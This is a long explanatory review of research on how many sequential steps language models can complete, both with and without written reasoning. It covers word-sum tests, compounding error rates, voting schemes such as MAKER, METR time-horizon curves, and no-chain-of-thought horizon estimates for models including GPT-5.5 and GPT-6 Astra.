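Sinha and colleagues tried three remedies that required no further training. In one, they told the model to check its previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models with chain of thought did better at first, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of room sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing. They often failed at the check, sometimes because they made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

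A sliding window, which showed Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns, worked better, and the fewer turns it showed, the longer the model kept going. This suits the word sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent repairing a large program may need a detail from hours earlier, so its software can't just delete old turns.

Sinha and colleagues tested majority voting by sampling many answers from Gemma3 12B at each turn and taking the most common. Together, the samples used about as many tokens as a chain of thought would have. Voting helped only slightly, much less than written reasoning did. A vote removes mistakes that differ between samples, but here every sample came from the same model reading the same history, so the samples could share the same mistakes. Voting also works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. With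 two words per turn and no written reasoning, the models almost always failed, so the most common answer was seldom right.

### How accuracy falls within one reply

The multi-turn results may not hold within a single reply, where the model sees no earlier answers of its own. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the constant-accuracy formula within one reply. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, had no tools. They were asked to replace every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add two long numbers, and multiply strings of Pauli operators (small matrices from quantum mechanics). The researchers lengthened each task and recorded how often the whole answer was right.

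The formula failed on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then fell much faster than a constant error rate would allow. Hou and colleagues describe the pattern with an error rate that grows with the length N of the task:

$$A(N) = e^{-\beta_0 \alpha^{N-1} N}$$

Here β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each extra step. If α is 1, this is the constant-accuracy formula again. With invented values of β₀ = 0.0001 and α = 1.01, task accuracy is 97% at 100 steps, 56% at 300 and 12% at 400. With a constant error rate of 0.0001, it would still be 96% at 400 steps.

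When accuracy falls steeply, the horizons at different success rates are closer together. In this invented case, the 80% horizon is about 230 steps and the 50% horizon about 313, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 3.1. If GPT-5's accuracy on the word sum falls in a similar way, its 50% horizon is well short of 6,760 words. However, Hou and colleagues could not settle on one curve. Three other curves with a sharp drop fitted about as well as theirs, and one of the three fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases.

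*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that such curves arise because small errors in attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier tokens, build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Its curve also has two parameters, which the paper interprets as a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. The curve closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, though it deviated in some cases. This fit supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it, since Hou and colleagues found that quite different curves can fit such data.

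Zhao examined individual steps, which whole-task scores do not show. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplied the current number by an entry from one list and added an entry from the other. It had to report the result of every step. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps, and Zhao ran each version eight times.

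With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Being part of a longer task made the same steps harder. Three further experiments showed the same effect. In one of them, on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the same steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps.

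Most of Qwen3-8B's loss in accuracy came from the longer lists in the instructions, even though they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for just the first 24 results, accuracy was 11.5 points lower than with short lists. Asking for 48 results instead of 24 made little further difference. On gpt-oss-20b, both the longer lists and the larger request seemed to matter. In the single-turn word sum, the list also gets longer as K rises, so a model may well handle each word less accurately in a list of 2,000 than in a list of 100. The p in the horizon formula would then depend on both the model and the task length.

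In another of these experiments, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, with the correct intermediate result as the starting number. The error rate returned to the level of a short task. This suggests that splitting a long task can help if someone can supply a correct result at the split.

### A million steps over millions of calls

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible subtasks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to help and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Reasoning models that write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks but fail almost every time with more.

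MAKER, the system Meyerson and colleagues built, makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. Separate calls avoid a long context and any record of earlier mistakes, but errors still compound. With an average of one mistake per 1,000 moves, the chance of a perfect solution would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶.

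MAKER therefore samples several answers for each move and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

$$p_{\text{vote}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes cuts the error rate per step from one in a thousand to about one in a million, and a lead of three cuts it to about one in a billion. The chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 35% with a lead of two and 99.9% with a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

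Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive, non-thinking OpenAI model. The system made every move correctly. Each move needed at least three answers, so the run took more than three million calls. The whole system achieved this result, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 mini has a horizon of a million steps in one turn.

The voting formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but Meyerson and colleagues found that they were not fully independent. For some moves, the first two answers were both wrong much more often than chance would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. MAKER discarded answers that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format, which reduced repeated mistakes.

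Using fewer steps per call also keeps the cost down, because two long answers rarely agree in every detail. Meyerson and colleagues derive a formula in which giving each call m steps multiplies the expected cost by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the accuracy per step. For calls of 1,000 steps, that is a factor of 2.7 if p is 99.9% but about 23,000 if p is 99%. The formula treats p as constant, so it probably understates the cost of long calls if accuracy falls with length, as Hou and colleagues and Zhao found.

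The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, a short description of the position contains everything the next call needs, and every move has one correct answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs steps small enough for the right answer to be the most likely one, and that finding such steps automatically is an open problem. They also point out that a short program could solve the puzzle. Still, their result refutes the idea that a fixed error rate per call puts a hard limit on the length of task a system can complete.

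### Does an AI agent have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the constant-accuracy idea to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using minutes of human work instead of steps. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

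This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

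Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. It fitted human performance less well. People succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes. The data also combined people of different ability, which by itself would make the curve flatter.

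On *LessWrong*, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* soon offered an alternative that does not involve steps. It treats an attempt at a task as a game between the agent and the task. In a Bradley–Terry model, each player has a score, and a player's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of both scores. If the task's score is its length t and the agent's score is its 50% horizon h, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t). A longer task is a stronger opponent, so the agent is less likely to succeed even if the task doesn't give it more chances to fail. This simple version puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is very close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

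In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, κ, for how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. The estimate was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

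The choice of curve has little effect near the 50% horizon and a very large effect at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the three curves predict:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Bradley–Terry, simple version | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |

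METR's curve is a Bradley–Terry curve with an adjustable slope. It fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but gave 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord thought the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before considering the data, but described 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain".

Zhao objects to the claim that the failure rate falls during a task. A curve of success against task length compares different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 40 minutes on the rest. Its overall success rate on 40-minute tasks is 28%. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, doubling the length to 80 minutes would square this to 8%. The agent instead succeeds on 13%, because nearly all its successes at 80 minutes are on the easier kind of task. The failure rate therefore seems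 to fall with length, although it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with κ below 1 is compatible with a falling, a constant or even a rising failure rate within each task.

Agreement between repeated runs of the same tasks shows how much tasks of similar length differ in difficulty for an agent. Suppose the agent succeeds in half of its attempts at such tasks. If they are all equally hard for it, it will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them. If it always solves half of them and never solves the others, it will succeed twice in a row on half. An analyst can allow for these differences when estimating how the failure rate changes within a task.

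Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling failure rate. The estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest agents in METR's older set of tasks, and for three of the five with suitable data in the newer set. These estimates assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. This kind of assumption failed in Zhao's own experiment, where the first 24 calculations became harder when 24 more followed. If the early parts of METR's longer tasks are also harder, for instance because they come with more material to read, the estimates could show a rising failure rate where there is none. Zhao recommends testing agents on tasks of different lengths that begin in the same way, and recording at fixed points whether each agent is still on track.

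## How far can a model get without writing out its reasoning?

The models that reached hundreds or thousands of steps in a single turn all reasoned in writing before they answered. Some researchers instead require an immediate answer, to find out how much a model can work out internally. They want to know this partly because developers who supervise a model by reading its reasoning can't see that internal work. Horizons measured this way are much shorter, and they depend even more on which tasks the testers choose.

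### Why written reasoning adds steps

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. To produce one token, the model runs through the stack once, from first layer to last, which researchers call a forward pass. Each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time, so the model can do a lot of work in parallel. But a calculation that depends on another's result has to happen in a later layer, and the number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions. A model with 80 layers can therefore do at most 80 layers of work in sequence before it produces a token.

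Written reasoning gets around this limit because once the model writes a subtotal such as "cherry makes 12", the next forward pass can use it from the first layer. With 50 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible sequence of computation in the 80-layer model grows from 80 layers to about 4,000. A model that must answer immediately has only one pass, or a few if the answer takes several tokens.

### The word sum without written reasoning

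Sinha and colleagues ran the single-turn word sum in this way on Qwen3-32B, Gemma3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. None could add more than six words with 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, the non-thinking counterpart of DeepSeek-R1, failed at four words. Size made little difference, even though Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as Qwen3-32B.

The fixed number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because a sum doesn't have to be worked out in sequence. A transformer could look up all the words at once in one layer and combine their values in another. In complexity theory, adding up a list of numbers belongs to a class of problems called TC0. A circuit can solve these in a fixed number of layers however long the input is, provided the layers can get wider and their components can count how many of their inputs are on. Sinha and colleagues concede that their single-turn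 test is "not future-proof", because a model could in theory learn the parallel method. The multi-turn version doesn't have this weakness, because the words arrive one at a time.

As a remedy, they tried a version in which each word stands for a 2×2 matrix of whole numbers from −9 to 9, and the model must multiply the matrices in the order of the list. Two of the matrices in their worked examples show that the order affects the product:

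$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Sinha and colleagues gave each model 50 rollouts. No model could multiply even two matrices without writing out its reasoning, but every model could handle substantially longer chains when it did.

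Sinha and colleagues place the matrix problem in TC1, a larger class in which the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. This is correct, but TC1 also contains everything in TC0, including ordinary addition, so their argument still needs a reason to think the matrix problem lies outside TC0. Carlo Mereghetti and Beatrice Palano gave one in a 2000 paper that Sinha and colleagues cite. They proved that TC0 circuits can't multiply arbitrary chains of 2×2 integer matrices unless TC0 equals NC1, a class between TC0 and TC1. Theorists generally believe the two are not equal, so the conclusion holds, though the relevant class is NC1, not TC1.

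Even so, a model could do much of the work of multiplying a chain of matrices in parallel. The order of the matrices matters but the grouping doesn't, so the model could multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of the results, and so on. Ten rounds would be enough for 1,024 matrices. The theory implies that no fixed number of layers is enough for every length, but it doesn't rule out that a model with dozens of layers could handle the lengths a tester would use.

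The failure at two matrices also has little to do with doing steps in sequence, since two matrices need only one product. Sinha and colleagues attribute the failure to the work within that product, which takes eight multiplications and four additions, besides looking up the matrices. The arithmetic gets harder in longer chains, because the entries typically have seven or eight digits by the tenth matrix. The matrix version would be a better test of sequential work for a model that could already do the first few products reliably.

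So neither version shows how far a transformer could get in one pass. Sinha and colleagues say their results describe current models and might change with further training.

### From steps to minutes

Other researchers measure the same ability in human working time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied METR's method to easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). For the human times, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The estimates seemed roughly reasonable to Greenblatt.

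In June 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended the method to many more subjects in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Their suite, Think Fast, has 43 benchmarks, including ones on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing out their reasoning before answering.

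The human time for a question means the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Some benchmarks already had data on this, and small trials with people provided the times for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest, using examples of human times as a guide.

As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by how much reasoning OpenAI's o3-mini, an older thinking model, needed to solve it. The model tried each question eight times, and they used the length of the shortest reasoning that led to a right answer. They dropped questions it never solved. This measure doesn't rely on estimates of human time, but it does depend on how one particular model tends to reason.

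Fitting the same kind of curve as METR gives GPT-5.5 a 50% time horizon of about three minutes. Measured by reasoning tokens instead, it answers half of the questions for which o3-mini needs about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. The three-minute figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes, because the estimate shifts with the choice of benchmarks and with errors in the human times.

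Since 2019, the time horizon without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days (interval: 167 to 691 days). On the o3-mini measure, it has doubled every 437 days. Ward and colleagues compare this growth with that on METR's software tasks, where models may reason in writing and the time horizon doubles every 182 days. The two time horizons grew at a similar rate until GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

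Dropping any single model or looking at one subject at a time made little difference to the estimated doubling time of about a year. Using only the questions with measured human times gave an estimate of 349 days but widened the interval to 166 to 1,883 days. The data therefore fit a horizon that doubles twice a year about as well as one that takes five years to double.

The figures of three minutes and six additions can't be compared directly because they measure different things. A model has to calculate the answer to a word sum, but Think Fast includes questions that test factual recall, and a model may immediately recall an answer that a person needs three minutes to work out. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think the suite has enough reasoning-heavy questions for the overall figure to track reasoning reasonably well. They also regard their figures as a lower bound,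 because models trained to think first rarely have to answer immediately, and better prompts might improve their answers.

### GPT-6 Astra and the ten invented benchmarks

Ward and colleagues expected the horizon to reach about seven minutes by 2028. In September 2026, members of the team tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 37 of the benchmarks and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra was at least as accurate as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, and its accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher on average. It scored 98% or more on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

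Those ten benchmarks are saturated, meaning that Astra solves nearly all of their tasks and they no longer show where it starts to fail. This made the horizon hard to estimate. The researchers fitted a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{a}}$$

Here h is the 50% horizon and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a is 1, this is the simple Bradley–Terry curve. For Astra on the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fit gave h = 2.5 hours and a = 0.276, so the curve was almost flat and a small change in the data could move the 50% point a long way. When the researchers repeated the fit on resampled data, the median estimate of h was 7.2 hours, and the interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

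To balance the ten saturated benchmarks, they added ten imaginary ones with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The table compares the two fits, and its last two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Data | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Predicted success on 8-hour tasks | Predicted success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 real benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 60 seconds | 42% | 32% |
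| 31 real and 10 invented | 19 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 14% | 6% |

The real benchmarks alone lead to the implausible prediction that Astra could immediately answer about a third of the questions that take a person a full working week. Adding the invented benchmarks removes this prediction but also cuts the 50% horizon to about an eighth of its length. The 80% horizon is about a minute with or without the invented benchmarks, because the suite has many real tasks of around that length.

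The 50% horizon also depends on how many imaginary benchmarks the researchers add. Adding one with 32-hour tasks lowers the median estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6 hours. Adding three, with tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, lowers it to 43 minutes, and adding 20, with tasks starting at one hour, lowers it to 13 minutes. Removing the saturated benchmarks instead gives 9.2 minutes, which the researchers consider too low because it ignores the tests on which Astra did best. They estimate that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

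A commenter on the post asked why it was reasonable to assume scores of zero. Adding them changed the estimate, so the fitted curve hadn't predicted them, and the assumption had to rest on other evidence. One of the researchers replied that the curve isn't informative when so many tasks are saturated. Astra already did badly on some short puzzles, and the suite could easily have included a few benchmarks that were too long for it. The researcher admitted that the method was "not super principled".

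The reply gives a good reason to distrust the 2.5-hour figure, but a weaker one for the zeros. Astra's failure on puzzles that take a person less than a minute suggests that some kinds of task are hard for it at any length, but doesn't show that it would fail at every kind of long task. It solved 79% of a set of programming problems from Codeforces, a competition website, without reasoning first. That result isn't directly comparable, because a program is a long answer and the model can work out parts of the problem as it writes. Still, a range of 15 to 40 minutes is a judgement about tasks nobody has given the model.

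### Large differences between benchmarks

The researchers also calculated separate horizons for the 16 benchmarks on which Astra's scores were neither near the maximum nor too erratic for a stable estimate. These horizons range from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours. The longest comes from a detection test, whose score is the share of cases the model catches at a fixed false-alarm rate rather than an ordinary success rate. On the tests of mathematics, language, coding and puzzles, the horizons range from 15 seconds to 32 minutes. The table gives a selection.

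| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 accuracy | Astra accuracy | Astra's 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop lookup | 63% | 100% | none (saturated) |
| Linguistics puzzles | 31% | 52% | 32 minutes (17 minutes to 1.5 hours) |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes (17 to 41 minutes) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract grid puzzles) | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes (2.6 minutes to 1.6 hours) |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes (1.3 to 1.7 minutes) |
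| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes (50 seconds to 2.1 minutes) |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds (7 to 25 seconds) |

Astra would usually fail a KenKen puzzle that takes a person one minute, even though its horizon of 15 to 40 minutes implies that it would solve most puzzles of that length. The flat curve comes partly from mixing easier and harder kinds of task.

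Accuracy and horizon can also rank the benchmarks differently. Astra solved 78% of the chess puzzles and only 31% of the sudokus, but its horizon is slightly longer on sudoku. A horizon depends on how long the tasks take people, so a low score on slow tasks can mean a longer horizon than a high score on quick ones.

The multi-hop lookup, in which each result determines what to look up next, is the closest of these tests to the word sum. Astra made no mistakes even with ten hops, the most that the test included, so the test doesn't show its limit. Following ten links in a row without writing anything down is a clear advance on GPT-5.5, though it doesn't show that Astra could add up ten words from a new dictionary, which also requires arithmetic. The pooled estimate doesn't reflect this advance because a perfect score has no 50% point.

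*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also suggests comparing GPT-5.5's three minutes with the median of Astra's horizons on the 16 individual benchmarks. It gives that median as two to three minutes, though the figures in its table work out at about four. The comparison would show hardly any improvement, but Astra's figure excludes the benchmarks Astra has saturated, while GPT-5.5's includes those GPT-5.5 had saturated.

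### How large was the improvement?

At one doubling every 373 days, going from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to GPT-6 Astra's 19 should have taken about two years and eight months, but the models came out only months apart. The pooled estimates can't establish a jump of this size, because Astra's range of 8 minutes to an hour lies entirely within GPT-5.5's range. The accuracy scores are better evidence, because both models answered questions from the same benchmarks.

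The two tests were not identical, however. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off, but GPT-6 Astra has no such setting, according to Willison. The researchers used its low setting and told it to operate in "immediate-recall mode" and give the answer as its first token. It did so and used no reasoning tokens. They had not used this prompt with earlier models, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions. They also took one answer per question instead of eight, but they don't think this made a meaningful difference.

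The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar improvement in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the institute estimated Astra's 50% horizon on competition problems without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be inflated because some of the problems may have been in the model's training data.

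The institute's 30.9 minutes falls within the range of 15 to 40 minutes for the whole Think Fast suite, but the 24 minutes for competition mathematics is a better comparison because it covers the same subject. The two mathematics results agree fairly well. Given the results for chess and KenKen, however, they don't support a half-hour horizon in general.

### Extra room and extra layers

A further experiment separates parallel work from sequential work by adding counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the end of each question. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but processing them gives the model more positions at which to calculate before it answers. They don't add layers, so the longest possible chain of calculations in a standard transformer would stay the same. With 500 numbers, the extra room for parallel work raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about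 12 percentage points, from 77%. On a test of computing hashes, which scramble an input through a fixed series of operations, accuracy rose by only about 4 points, from 20%.

Astra may also be able to do more work in sequence than earlier models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that part of its architecture is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Each extra loop would lengthen the chain of calculations in a forward pass without written reasoning. This would fit the researchers' observation that Astra clearly improved on tasks that need sequential reasoning, such as multi-hop lookup and the ARC-AGI puzzles.

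Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, is more cautious about press accounts of Astra and thinks one journalist may have misunderstood the method or meant a different one. Reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and Raschka thinks a larger model would have the same effect. We can't tell from the benchmark scores whether a model repeats its layers or has more of them, because either design could let it follow a longer chain of lookups before answering.

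## Which choices in the test change the number of steps?

GPT-5 reached 2,176 words under one set of test rules. The same model could get a different result if a tester changed how much it may write, how it must present its answer, whether it may run code, how often it has to succeed or how many words it receives at a time.

### The output cap

An output cap is the maximum number of tokens a model may produce in one turn, including its reasoning before the answer. Sinha and colleagues report a cap of 32,000 tokens per turn for thinking models and 10,000 for models with chain-of-thought prompting. If a model reaches the cap before it gives its total, the reply counts as wrong, even if the model had made no mistake up to that point.

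A cap of 32,000 tokens leaves 14.7 tokens per word at 2,176 words, 74 at Claude Sonnet 4's 432 words, and 267 at Gemini 2.5 Pro's 120 words. Whether 14.7 is enough depends on how the model writes. A terse line such as "alarm 88, 57" takes perhaps seven tokens. A sentence such as "The next word is alarm, which is worth 88, so the total goes from −31 to 57" takes about 25, and a model that wrote one for every word would reach the cap after 1,280 words.

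A wordy model can therefore have a shorter horizon than a terse one that is no more accurate. Suppose that four models all have a constant step accuracy of 99.99% and differ only in the number of tokens they use per word:

| Tokens per word | Longest list that fits under the cap | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,200 words | about 2,231 words |
| 20 | 1,600 words | 1,600 words |
| 40 | 800 words | 800 words |
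| 80 | 400 words | 400 words |

Only the first model's horizon reflects its accuracy, because the other three would run out of tokens while still getting at least 85% of their sums right.

Sinha and colleagues give a 32,000-token cap for thinking models in general and write that they "ensure that these token limits are sufficient to complete the required computations". They describe the cap as consistent with the limits on OpenRouter, the service through which they ran the frontier models. But the sampling settings listed beside it are only for Gemma3 and Qwen3, so it isn't certain that GPT-5 and its three competitors had the same cap. If GPT-5 did, it averaged fewer than 15 tokens per word, so it either wrote very tersely or used a shortcut such as counting how often each word occurs.

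Claude Sonnet 4's result is the most important one to check, because a model could easily use 74 tokens per word if it wrote a sentence for each word and then went through the list again. Gemini 2.5 Pro had so much room per word that the cap is less likely to explain its low count. Sinha and colleagues published the average number of tokens that Qwen3-32B and Gemma3 12B used in another experiment. The same figures for the frontier models would show how close each came to the cap.

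Other users of the test have allowed more tokens. The command printed in *AI Hedonic Treadmill* allows 100,000 tokens for each turn of ten words, or 10,000 per word. A cap that high could hardly have affected the scores, but Sinha and colleagues may have used a different one.

The simplest way to find out whether a cap matters is to raise it and rerun the test. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports such a check on Claude Opus 4.5. The researcher was concerned because the model's time horizon had not clearly levelled off within its token budget. An agent with too few tokens might rush to submit many of its solutions at the very end. The researcher quadrupled the budget to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. That budget covers a whole task with many turns, whereas the same check on the word sum would need a higher cap on a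 single reply. Without new runs, testers could still count how many failed replies ended because they reached the cap.

### How much the model reasons

Whether a model reasons in writing has by far the largest effect of any choice in the word sum. Written reasoning raises the number of words a model can handle from six or fewer to more than a hundred. Sinha and colleagues found that it also enabled all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models to handle two words per turn. At ten words per turn their accuracy fell again, but the larger models kept going for longer than the smaller ones.

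For thinking models, the amount of reasoning is another setting. OpenAI, for example, lets developers set GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high. Sinha and colleagues list their model settings, but not the effort level for GPT-5. A higher level could lengthen the horizon by giving the model more chances to catch its own mistakes. It could also shorten the horizon if the number of tokens is capped. A model that uses ten tokens per word, for instance, can't go through a list of 2,176 words twice within 32,000 tokens.

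Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, seems to matter much less. Sinha and colleagues repeated their main multi-turn experiment at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, and saw the same trends. They ran this check on Qwen3 and Gemma3 without written reasoning, so it doesn't show whether temperature matters for thinking models in a single turn.

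### Format rules and the prompt

Some rollouts fail because the model puts its answer in the wrong format. In the multi-turn experiments without written reasoning, about 10% of samples had a format error, and the smaller models made more of these errors. A 10% format error rate accounts for half of the failures that an 80% success rate allows, so a model with that rate must get 89% of its other answers right to reach 80% overall.

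Under the constant-accuracy formula, a model with a step accuracy of 99.9% and no format errors has an 80% horizon of about 223 steps and a 50% horizon of about 693. If 10% of its replies have the wrong format regardless of length, the 80% horizon drops by almost half, to about 118 steps, while the 50% horizon drops by about 15%, to about 587. Format errors therefore shorten the horizon proportionally more when the tester demands a higher success rate.

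Sinha and colleagues had a good reason to reject answers in which a Qwen3 model wrote a whole addition between the answer tags. A more lenient program could have accepted the last number, but the model would then have used written reasoning in an experiment meant to exclude it. Thinking made such errors negligible in Qwen3, so they are unlikely to explain much of the gap between GPT-5 and the other thinking models.

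The prompt can also change whether a model reasons at all. Gemma3 models told to think step by step stopped doing so after a few turns if the conversation showed only their earlier answers, because they copied that pattern instead of following the instruction. Sinha and colleagues therefore kept the reasoning from every earlier turn, which made the conversation grow much faster. With ten words per turn, Gemma3 12B eventually filled its context window (the total amount of text a model can handle at once), and from then on all its replies had the wrong format. On a graph of its accuracy, this lack of space would look like a collapse in arithmetic.

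### Two versions of the same paper

The published step counts also changed between the first version of the paper (September 2025) and the final one. Kellogg (2025) reproduced a passage from the first version in *Why do LLMs fail at long horizon tasks?*, a Bluesky thread. The table compares that passage with the final text.

| Model | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | over 1,000 steps | 2,176 steps |
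| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 432 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 200 steps | over 100 steps |
| DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning | fails at two steps | fails at four steps |

DeepSeek-R1's score may not have changed. Kellogg also listed the models' scores, apparently from a chart in the first version, and put R1 at 120 steps. The listed scores for Grok 4 (384) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (120) match the final version. If the chart was right, the final version only corrected a wrong number in the text.

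The two figures for GPT-5 are also consistent, since 2,176 is over 1,000. Sinha and colleagues may first have stopped searching at around 1,000 words and later tried longer lists. They may also have raised the output cap or changed the reasoning setting. The part of the final paper that reports the new figure does not give the reason. The change matters when comparing models, because GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 went from "more than double" to fivefold while Claude's figure stayed the same.

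The change for models without written reasoning looks more like a real difference in results. The first version reported that models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed at even two steps, while in the final version the best of these models managed about six at most. The final paper's appendix still says that models without thinking fail at two steps, but this refers to Qwen3 and Gemma3 in the multi-turn test, where they had to get two words right repeatedly. For a model that can handle only a few words, a small change in the prompt or the format rules could easily add or remove a step or two.

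### The required success rate

If step accuracy were constant, GPT-5's 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon of 2,176 steps. With a binding output cap, the two horizons could be almost equal, because nearly all replies would succeed just below the limit and fail just above it. Publishing both horizons can therefore help readers spot a cap. If the 50% horizon is only slightly longer than the 80% horizon, the lengths of the failed replies are worth checking.

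### Many short turns or a few long ones

How hard a list is for a model depends on whether it arrives in many short turns or a few long ones. Sinha and colleagues tested two models, keeping the total number of steps fixed and varying the number of words per turn.

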